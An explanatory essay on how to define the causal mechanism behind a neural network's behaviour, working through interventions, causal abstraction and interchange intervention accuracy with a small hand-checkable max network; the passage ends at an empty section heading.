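# How to define the causal mechanism behind a neural network's behaviour

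## What a definition of mechanism has to settle

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so nobody can look up how a network carries out its task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the network's insides. It usually aims to identify the mechanism behind a behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase or adding two numbers, but researchers do not agree on what counts as a mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in attention from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations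 support an explanation.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that, in one obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and functions account for every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), compare this position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But a full record of the arithmetic does not tell a reader how the network does what it does. A mechanism therefore has to leave out some of the detail, and the difficulty is deciding which details can be left out.

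### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations vary.

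A network's computation graph has a dot for each unit and an arrow wherever one unit's output feeds into another. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, researchers often use larger pieces as the dots. These are typically attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and the blocks of units that transform the information at each position.

Here is a very small network, the max network, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

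- a = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- b = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- c = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z = (a + b + c) / 2

If x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.4, then a = 0.3, b = 0 and c = 1.1, so z = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, the larger of the two inputs. The same holds for any positive inputs. One of a and b always equals the gap between the inputs and the other is zero, so a + b = |x1 − x2|. For positive inputs, c is their sum. So z is half the sum of the inputs plus half the gap between them, which equals the larger input.

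A behaviour is what a network outputs over a stated set or distribution of inputs. For the max network, let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on [0,1]. The network returns the larger number everywhere on this unit square, but not for all inputs. On the inputs −1 and −2, it has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, and it outputs 0.5 instead of −1. The choice of inputs also affects which parts of the network count as the mechanism. The ReLU in unit c has no effect on the unit square, because the sum there is never negative, so whether it belongs to the mechanism depends on which inputs the behaviour covers.

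### Causes and interventions

Every network is a causal model. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with the rest held fixed, can change the value that the second's rule gives. In the max network, the inputs are parents of a, b and c, which are the parents of z.

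The literature on causal models calls each of these rules a "mechanism". In that sense the max network has four mechanisms, one each for a, b, c and z, and all of them are already known. It is better to call them rules, to avoid confusion with the mechanism that interpretability researchers look for. That is the mechanism behind a whole behaviour, and it may include many rules or summarise them.

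An intervention changes a rule and recomputes everything downstream. A hard intervention replaces the rule with a constant. With inputs 0.7 and 0.4, setting a to 0 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.55. Setting b to 0 changes nothing on these inputs because b is already 0, but it would change the output on inputs 0.4 and 0.7. A soft intervention replaces the rule with another one. For example, removing the ReLU from unit a, so that a = x1 − x2, leaves the output correct when x1 is larger but makes the network return the average of the inputs when x2 is larger.

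The reason to intervene on activations rather than only record them comes from interventionism, a view of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Very roughly, C is a cause of E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines "the right way" by four conditions that go back to Woodward's work. The intervention must take over control of C completely. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C, as a placebo effect does in a drug trial. It must not share a cause with E that acts on E by a route that bypasses C, and it must leave E's other causes as they were. These conditions are hard to meet in experiments on brains or economies, but overwriting one activation in a network meets them by construction, as long as the researcher does not choose the new value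 by looking at the current input.

The same entry gives two systems of equations that agree on every observed correlation but disagree about what an intervention would do. The same problem arises for the max network. On every input from the unit square, z = a + x2, because a is x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and zero when x2 is larger. Someone who had only recorded activations could therefore propose that the network computes its output by adding a to x2, and that b and c have no effect. Further recordings on such inputs would never refute this proposal, but an intervention shows that the network computes its output differently. If a is set to 0 on the inputs 0.7 and 0.4, the proposal predicts an output of 0.4, but the network gives 0.55.

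Philosophers have long complained that this account of causation is circular, because an intervention is a kind of cause. The encyclopedia entry grants that the account cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. I think this matters little for neural networks, because the rules are given and nobody doubts that they are causal.

 

A bigger worry is that interventionism counts every multiplication in a network as a cause but does not identify any set or summary of them as the mechanism.

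### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Other philosophers, the "new mechanists", took up that problem through case studies from biology. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. In their view, a full description of a mechanism A→B→C has to give the activity behind each arrow.

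Machamer and colleagues' definition is one of several. Earlier, in 1996, Stuart Glennan had required parts to interact according to direct causal laws. Machamer and colleagues rejected this requirement because biology rarely has such laws. Woodward required that one could change the rule for each part without changing the rules for the others. Many philosophers have since settled on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls a "minimal mechanism": parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. According to the entry, one can read terms such as "parts" and "responsible for" in lax or demanding ways.

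For neural networks, the lax reading rules out very little. The three hidden units of the max network qualify as a mechanism, and so would a description of the transistors that run it. Woodward's stricter requirement does not help much either, because every network meets it if a researcher can overwrite any unit's rule and leave the others alone, which is always possible. The minimal definition is right that a mechanism is always the mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines what the mechanism includes, as the idle ReLU in unit c illustrates.

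The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation, which are the computational level (what a system computes and why), the algorithmic level (the representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (the physical machinery). For the max network, the computational level is "return the larger number" and the implementation level is three ReLUs whose outputs are summed and halved. The algorithmic level has more than one candidate. The network could be adding half the gap between the inputs to half their sum, or comparing the inputs and copying the larger one.

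In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) doubted that finding the right part is enough to explain a behaviour. If someone found a "grandmother cell", which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, we would know that it exists, but not why it does or how other cells could give rise to it. His test of understanding was whether we could program the same thing ourselves. Marr did not use "mechanism" in today's sense, however. An earlier version of his levels of analysis, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four levels, with "mechanisms" below the algorithm and just above the hardware. Geiger and colleagues, who also build on Marr, look for explanations at the algorithmic level.

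### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The name of the field does not settle the matter. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work on image networks apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The term then spread to language models, where another research community was already asking similar questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four current uses:

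- research on the causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
- work by a particular community, which grew up around AI safety
- interpretability research of every kind

A definition can be right or wrong only under the causal use of the term. This use excludes studies that only test inputs and outputs or only correlate activations with inputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the discovery of induction heads as an example of work that qualifies. These attention heads help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier in the text.

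Some researchers go further and require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet this requirement, because one would still have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction. The new mechanists make the same demand when they rule out missing arrows. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the requirement would exclude most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "mechanism" for any organisation of activations, units or transformations that together produce a behaviour, which is about as permissive as the philosophers' minimal definition.

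Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to draw the boundary by the kind of explanation on offer. For them, mechanistic interpretability produces explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network itself, and leaves aside the prompts, tools and sampling methods around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that are really there in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
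- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Correlations, general laws and appeals to purpose do not count.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a given distribution of data. The rival model z = a + x2 is perfectly faithful behaviourally, which shows how weak that requirement is.

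The stronger notion still needs work before anyone could apply it. The algorithm "half the sum plus half the gap" has a step that computes the gap, |x1 − x2|, but no single unit in the max network holds that number, only a and b together. Comparing the algorithm with the network requires a translation between them, and "closely match" does not specify which translations are allowed or how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this. They endorse the maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that the choice of measure depends on the interpreter's goals.

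They do assume that a network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to extract. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one true way to decompose a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of them as the real level, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They seem right about levels, but a useful description is not always a mechanism. For example, z = a + x2 is simpler than the true description and predicts outputs on the unit square just as accurately. Someone who accepts many levels still needs a test for whether a description at any level is a mechanism.

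### Three answers and three standards

A usable definition has to specify what kind of object a mechanism is, what test a candidate must pass, and which behaviour the mechanism is meant to explain, including the inputs and the measure of error. The new mechanists are fairly clear about the kind of object and insist on identifying the phenomenon to be explained, but they leave the test loose. Interventionism provides a test but doesn't specify which objects to apply it to.

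Researchers have proposed three main kinds of object that a mechanism could be. In causal abstraction, the mechanism is an algorithm that the network implements, meaning a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of matched interventions on the network. In work on circuits, it is a subgraph of the network's computation that produces the behaviour. In work on heuristic arguments, it is an argument for estimating the behaviour from the network's structure.

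Finding the responsible subgraph and stating the algorithm need not be competing goals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as two phases of the same project. It also objects that a yes-or-no definition of causal abstraction cannot show when one explanation is better or more complete than another.

Three standards help to compare the proposals. **Precision** is how exactly a definition specifies what counts as the mechanism. Two researchers applying a precise definition to the same network, behaviour and candidate mechanism would have to reach the same verdict. **Tractability** is how much work it takes to apply the definition, both in finding a candidate and in checking it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues count researchers' time as well as computing power. **Coverage** is how much of a network's behaviour the definition can explain,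 which at present is often little. According to the same survey, most methods for finding circuits in language models explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviours people care about may unfold over many tokens.

The complete list of a network's weights would do very well on all three if it counted as an explanation of the network. The verdict would be exact, the search would take no work and the coverage would be total, but no one would understand the network any better. Any useful definition must therefore require some simplification. Compression alone is not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand.

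## When an algorithm counts as what the network computes

In causal abstraction, the mechanism behind a behaviour is an algorithm that still describes the network correctly when someone intervenes on the network. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head "implements copying". According to Barez and colleagues, this description is causally correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as interventions on the network. To apply this test, the researcher has to specify which interventions correspond and what counts as the same effect.

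There are two natural accounts of how the max network finds the larger number. Capital letters stand for the variables of an algorithm, and small letters for those of the network. The sum-and-gap algorithm is:

- D = |X1 − X2|
- S = X1 + X2
- Z = (D + S) / 2

The compare-and-select algorithm is:

- W = 1 if X1 > X2, and 0 otherwise
- Z = X1 if W = 1, and X2 if W = 0

Sum-and-gap and compare-and-select both give the right output for every pair of positive inputs. Only sum-and-gap is a causal abstraction of the network, unless one limits or changes the interventions.

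### The commuting equation

Geiger and colleagues build their definition from causal models. A model's signature lists its variables and their possible values, and a total setting gives every variable a value. If no variable affects itself through the others, exactly one total setting satisfies all the model's rules, and this is the model's solution. Running the max network on the inputs (1, 3) sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 3, and the solution then has a = 0, b = 2, c = 4 and z = 3. Fixing some variables with a hard intervention usually changes the solution.

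To compare a network L with an algorithm H, one needs two translations. The first, τ, turns total settings of the network into total settings of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω if the following equation holds for every intervention I that ω covers:

τ(Solve(L after I)) = Solve(H after ω(I))

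To get the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. To get the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two routes commute if they always end at the same total setting. The equation compares total settings, so the algorithm's intermediate variables must match as well as its output.

ω must also meet two conditions. Every allowed intervention on the algorithm needs at least one counterpart in the network. And if one intervention on the network extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must keep every value that the other's translation fixes. Otherwise, fixing one activation could translate to setting a variable in the algorithm to 1, while fixing a second activation as well could translate to setting the same variable to 0.

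So far, τ could use any activations to compute any variable of the algorithm. Constructive abstraction restricts τ with an alignment map, which assigns each variable of the algorithm a non-overlapping group of network variables and a function that computes the variable's value from the group's values. Network variables without a counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover group. The alignment map determines both τ and ω, and ω is defined only for interventions that set whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the commuting equation holds for this τ and ω.

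For sum-and-gap, the group for D contains a and b, and its function adds them. The group for S contains only c, and the inputs and the output correspond to themselves. If the network runs on (1, 3) with a and b set to the values they take on (5, 2), which are 3 and 0, it outputs (3 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 3.5. In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets D to 3 while S stays at 4, so Z is also 3.5. The outputs match for any values of a and b, even a combination that no input produces, such as a = b = 1, because a and b affect the output only through their sum. Interventions on c, the inputs and the output also commute, so sum-and-gap commutes with every intervention that its alignment map covers.

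The alignment map does not cover interventions on a alone. Setting a to 0 reduces the gap to 0 on the inputs (5, 2) but leaves it at 2 on the inputs (1, 3), so no single value of D corresponds to this intervention. A researcher who wants to know what a does separately from b needs a more detailed algorithm.

### How the definition became stricter

The commuting equation comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017). *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* studies when two models with different levels of detail can both be causal descriptions of the same system. Its motivating example is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Diets that raised total cholesterol increased the risk in some studies and lowered it in others, because the total combines low-density cholesterol, which raises the risk, with high-density cholesterol, which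 lowers it. Two diets can therefore have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on heart disease, and no rule based only on the total can predict both.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that some simplifications are exact. One can drop variables that no intervention acts on. In a linear model, one can also replace a group of causes with their average and a group of effects with theirs, if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. They noted that these results depend on which interventions are allowed and would not hold for a larger set.

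A smaller set of allowed interventions causes the opposite problem. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider two unrelated models, each with one fixed set of background conditions. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, each model is an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) similarly notes that the connection between the models is weaker when the equation has to hold for fewer distributions.

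Beckers and Halpern also show that a free choice of ω can hide real differences. In one of their models X2 copies X1, and in another the two variables are independent. The models still pass as equivalent if ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set both variables to 1". Their solution is a series of stricter definitions:

- A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the background conditions.
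- In a τ-abstraction, τ determines ω, and τ has to reach every state of the simpler model.
- In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the simpler model also needs a counterpart.
- A constructive abstraction adds the non-overlapping groups.

One of their examples has 99 voters and two advertisements that might sway them. The simpler model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and records who won. Changing one person's vote has no counterpart in the simpler model, just as setting a alone has no counterpart in sum-and-gap.

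Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Constructive abstraction is now the usual starting point for neural networks. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, credits Geiger and colleagues with the first application to AI models. Their 2025 version leaves out probability because the networks they study are deterministic. It also allows interventions that edit a rule instead of replacing it, which helps when a variable is spread over several units.

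### Three ways to simplify a model

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment map is a combination of three operations:

- **Marginalization** removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children.
- **Variable merge** turns a group of variables into one variable, whose values are combinations of the old ones.
- **Value merge** treats several values of a variable as the same value.

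These three operations are enough because an alignment map has only three ingredients. We marginalize the leftover group, merge each remaining group into a single variable, and then use the group's function to merge that variable's values. To get sum-and-gap from the max network, we merge a and b into a pair and then merge all pairs with the same sum, so (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) both become D = 0.3. D no longer shows which input was larger, but the output unit never uses that information.

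An alignment map can always be broken down this way, but the result is not always an abstraction. In particular, merging values produces an abstraction only if the merged values have the same effects on the remaining variables. This holds for adding a and b but not for adding the two kinds of cholesterol. Geiger and colleagues relate value merging to Stephen Yablo's philosophical example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it did so because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The causal model should therefore merge the shades of red.

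The operations can reduce an algorithm from its individual steps to its overall result. Geiger and colleagues do this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. Marginalizing the comparisons leaves the state of the list after each pass. Merging the successive values at each position, and then keeping only the value they settle on, leaves a model that maps unsorted lists to sorted ones.

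The same is possible for the max network. Marginalizing all three hidden units leaves the rule "z is the larger of x1 and x2", which is a constructive abstraction with no intermediate steps. At the other extreme, the network is an abstraction of itself. Causal abstraction can show that an algorithm is faithful to the network at some level of detail, but it does not determine which level to use. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, to be used alongside other frameworks.

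### Why compare-and-select fails

To test compare-and-select, let a and b form the group for W, with W = 1 if a is positive and W = 0 otherwise. Unit c goes into the leftover group. Without interventions, this mapping works on every positive input. The table shows what happens on the inputs (1, 3) when a researcher sets a and b to other values.

| Intervention | Network | Sum-and-gap | Compare-and-select |
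|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a = 3, b = 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, a and b have the values they take on the inputs (5, 2), where the first number is larger. The algorithm therefore selects the first number of the current input, which is 1. The network instead adds the imported gap of 3 to the current sum of 4 and halves the result.

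The network and the algorithm disagree every time an intervention reverses the comparison, not just in this example. Any values of a and b that come from a real input are zero or positive, so the network's output is never below the average of its two inputs. When the comparison is reversed, the algorithm returns the smaller input, which is always below the average.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless present compare-and-select as a constructive abstraction of this network, to illustrate the three operations. They first marginalize c, which turns the output rule into z = (a + b + x1 + x2) / 2, and then merge a and b into a pair. Both steps are correct. Finally, they merge the pair's values into a single bit, which is 1 if a ≥ 0. As printed, this test is always true, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Changing it to a > 0, and using a strict comparison of the inputs so that ties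 match too, gives the right bit on ordinary runs.

The value merge still fails, and a better output rule would not fix it. The pairs (3, 0) and (1, 0) both give W = 1, but on the inputs (1, 3) the network outputs 3.5 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Any rule for Z that depends only on the inputs and W must return the same number for both pairs.

Compare-and-select is indeed an exact transformation of the network if one allows interventions on the inputs and the output but not on a and b. This is a heavy restriction because nobody can then test whether W does anything. The false model z = a + x2 also passes under the same restriction.

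Soft interventions offer a better defence of compare-and-select as the algorithm the network computes. Setting W = 1 corresponds to removing the ReLU from unit a, so that a = x1 − x2, and holding b at 0. The output is then (x1 − x2 + x1 + x2) / 2 = x1, whichever input is larger. Setting W = 0 corresponds to holding a at 0 and removing the ReLU from b, so that b = x2 − x1 and the output is x2. If we read W from which unit is non-zero and exclude ties, compare-and-select commutes with these interventions. So the network contains a comparison, in the sense that one ReLU lets its input through and the other blocks it. The activations a and b also carry the size of the gap between x1 and x2, which is why transplanting them changes more than W.

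Whether compare-and-select is "what the network computes" therefore depends on the interventions. The definition is precise once the network, algorithm, alignment map and set of interventions are fixed, but a claim that doesn't specify the interventions is incomplete.

### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely have weights as tidy as those of the max network. Suppose the weight from a to the output is 0.52 instead of 0.5. On the inputs (1, 3), setting a to 3 and b to 0 now gives 3.56, while setting a to 0 and b to 3 still gives 3.5. The two pairs have the same sum but now give different outputs, so sum-and-gap is no longer an exact abstraction, although it describes the network almost as well as before.

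Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, deal with this by measuring the distance between the results of the two routes in the commuting equation. If the largest distance over all allowed interventions and background conditions is at most α, the simpler model is an α-approximate abstraction. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

The researcher chooses how to measure distance, because people care about different things. Someone who does not mind wrong predictions about a variable can give it zero weight. Instead of the worst-case error, the researcher can use the average error over background conditions or the probability of a large error. The researcher can also weight interventions by how likely they are. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to make one corner very hot and leave the rest freezing, even if the average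 is 70°F, so that intervention would get little weight.

Geiger and colleagues reduce all this to three choices for the researcher: a measure of similarity or distance between two total settings of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. In their example, a simpler model rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its answer is 10 less than the true sum, also rounded down, whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5. The worst-case error is 10.

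For the max network, these choices can make compare-and-select look perfect or useless. Let the inputs be independent and uniform on [0,1]. A swap runs the network on one input, the base, with the values of a and b from another input, the source, drawn independently. If the source's first number is larger, the network outputs half the base's sum plus half the source's gap. The algorithm outputs the base's x1, which is half the base's sum plus half of x1 − x2. The error is half the difference between the source's gap and the base's x1 − x2, and the other case is symmetrical. Working through the probabilities gives these scores:

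| Interventions | Measure and statistic | Score of compare-and-select |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the inputs only | Average error in the output | 0 |
| Swaps of a and b | Average error in the output | 7/30, about 0.23 |
| Swaps of a and b | Worst error in the output | 1 |
| Swaps of a and b | Share of outputs within 0.1 | About 26% |
| Swaps of a and b | Share of exact matches | 0% |

Sum-and-gap scores perfectly in every row. The average error of compare-and-select depends heavily on the mix of interventions. If nine out of ten interventions only set the inputs, the error falls from 0.23 to about 0.02, although the algorithm is no better.

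The measure determines which mistakes count, including whether the intermediate variables have to match or only the output. The distribution determines which interventions matter and how much, and the statistic determines whether good results elsewhere can make up for a rare failure. Geiger and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, since safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs but not others. But it reduces precision, because two researchers can agree on the network, the algorithm and the alignment map and still reach opposite verdicts. One common set of choices gives interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

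### A more general theory

*Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews several competing definitions of abstraction, some of which use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) unify many of them in one framework. They start from queries, things one can compute from a model, such as its output when certain variables are fixed. An abstraction translates between the queries of two models so that translating and then computing gives the same result as computing and then translating. In category theory, such a translation is called a natural transformation.

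The translation between network and algorithm can go in either direction. Exact transformations translate specific interventions on the network upwards into interventions on the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstraction is fundamentally a downward translation, in which fixing the algorithm's variable D becomes fixing the network's variables a and b, whatever the values.

Their framework also leads to a stricter definition, in which each rule of the algorithm must match a particular part of the network's computation. Sum-and-gap meets this definition. Units a and b together reproduce the rule for D, unit c reproduces the rule for S, and the output unit reproduces the rule for Z. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

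## Testing an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs

The commuting equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment map covers. We can check this with a little algebra for the max network. In a trained network with thousands of units, researchers have to try interventions one at a time and choose which values to write into the activations. They usually take these values from another run of the same network.

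In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of a group of units. They then run it on a base input, replace the group's activations with the recorded values and recompute everything downstream. They also run the algorithm on the base input, with the matching variable set to the value it has on the source input. The algorithm passes the test if its output matches the network's. The swaps of a and b in the max network were interchange interventions. A test can also use several source inputs, with a different group of units taking its values from each.

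### Why the values come from real inputs

A network's reaction to arbitrary activation values may have nothing to do with how it normally works. Geiger and colleagues discuss steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. Steering can work even on units that have the same value for every input. Such units are useful for controlling the network, but they cannot help it distinguish between inputs. An interchange intervention on them has no effect because their base and source values are identical.

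Using real inputs also determines most of the alignment map. The researcher chooses the groups and specifies how the network encodes the algorithm's inputs and outputs, then runs both the network and the algorithm on each input and labels each group's activations with the value of the matching variable. On the input (0.7, 0.4), the max network has a = 0.3 and b = 0, while sum-and-gap has D = 0.3, so the activation pair (0.3, 0) gets the label 0.3. No input produces the pair (1, 1), so it gets no label.

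Sometimes the same activation would need two different labels. Suppose we match unit c to W, the comparison bit in compare-and-select. The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give c = 4, but W is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No function of c can produce W, so we can reject the match without swapping any activations.

Lorenz and Tull define interchange abstraction as constructive abstraction restricted to the states that swaps can produce. An algorithm can meet this weaker definition and still be wrong about other states.

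Swaps can still produce unnatural states. Each group has values that some input produces, but the combination may be one that no input produces. With the base (0.1, 0.1) and the source (0.9, 0.1), replacing a and b in the max network with their source values gives a = 0.8, b = 0 and c = 0.2. Only the input (0.5, −0.3) would produce this state, and it lies outside the unit square. If base and source are independent and uniform on the unit square, one swap in six leads to a state that no input in the square produces.

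*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves a similar result for activations that fill a ball. In two dimensions, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. With enough swaps of this kind, some are certain to produce points outside the ball.

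### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let L(b, s) be the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, translated into the algorithm's terms. Let H(b, s) be the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then:

IIA = (number of tested pairs with L(b, s) = H(b, s)) / (number of tested pairs)

If some swaps are more likely than others, IIA is the probability that the outputs agree for a swap drawn from a stated distribution.

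Ordinary input-output accuracy is the special case where the source and base are always the same input. The swap then writes back the values already there, so the score is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Compare-and-select passes this test but fails when the source differs from the base.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output under the intervention, not its rules, graph or other variables. For example, if a researcher swaps only the gap D, sum-and-gap gets the same score as an algorithm with no variable S and the rule Z = (D + X1 + X2) / 2. To test whether the network has a separate sum, the researcher also has to swap c.

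### A task small enough to test completely

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one matches. The obvious algorithm is a small tree:

- Y1 = True if X1 = X2, and False otherwise
- Y2 = True if X3 = X4, and False otherwise
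- Z = True if Y1 = Y2, and False otherwise

They built a network by hand to implement this algorithm. Two numbers encode each of the four shapes, so the network has eight input units. In the first hidden layer, four units handle the first pair and four handle the second. Each group of four subtracts one shape's numbers from the other's in both directions and applies ReLU, just as units a and b do in the max network. If the shapes in a pair match, all four units in its group are zero. The later layers combine the two groups into an answer.

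The alignment map assigns the first four units to Y1, the other four to Y2 and the two output units to Z. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group. Running every input through the network determines which value each activation pattern represents. The Y1 units have seven possible patterns. Matching shapes produce all zeros, which means True, and the six ordered pairs of different shapes produce the other six patterns, which mean False.

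The base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), whose second pair matches. Replacing the base's Y2 with the source's makes both variables True, so the algorithm's output becomes True. Copying the four activations for Y2 from the source run into the base run also changes the network's output to True.

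There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable requires a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the commuting equation holds for all of these interventions, so this network has an IIA of exactly 100%.

The example also shows that a worthless alignment can score 56% on swaps of Y1. If a researcher mistakenly assigned Y1 to units that do nothing, swapping those units would never change the answer. Leaving the answer unchanged is correct only when the source and base have the same value of Y1. Two random shapes match one time in three, so a random source and base have the same value in 5/9 of cases.

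### Learning where a variable is

Training rarely puts each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

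The network answers True if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. If h1 represents the first input, copying h1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to True. But h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the answer stays False. If we first rotate the activations back by 20°, each coordinate equals one input. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then undoing the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network answers True.

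Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions for each variable. For a single variable, let the columns of a matrix R be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace for this variable. The swap replaces the base activations h_b with:

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

h_s stands for the source activations, and Rᵀh_s gives their coordinates in the subspace. The formula puts these coordinates in place of the original ones and keeps the part of the original activations perpendicular to the subspace. DAS adjusts R in small steps to make the network's output after the swap as close as possible to the algorithm's, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

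In the max network, the single direction along which a and b increase equally is enough for the gap D. With base (1, 3) and source (5, 2), swapping along this direction changes a and b from (0, 2) to (0.5, 2.5). Their sum is now 3, as in the source, and the output is 3.5, as sum-and-gap predicts. But no input makes both a and b positive, so a swap along a learned direction can give even a single group values that it never has on any input. This is harmless here because the output unit only uses the sum.

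Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on hierarchical equality instead of building one by hand. In its first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% for the tree algorithm. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached 60%, and the alignment to individual units that was closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. By the third layer, DAS did little better than chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons. These scores come from the data that DAS used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated.

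### From Alpaca to Llama

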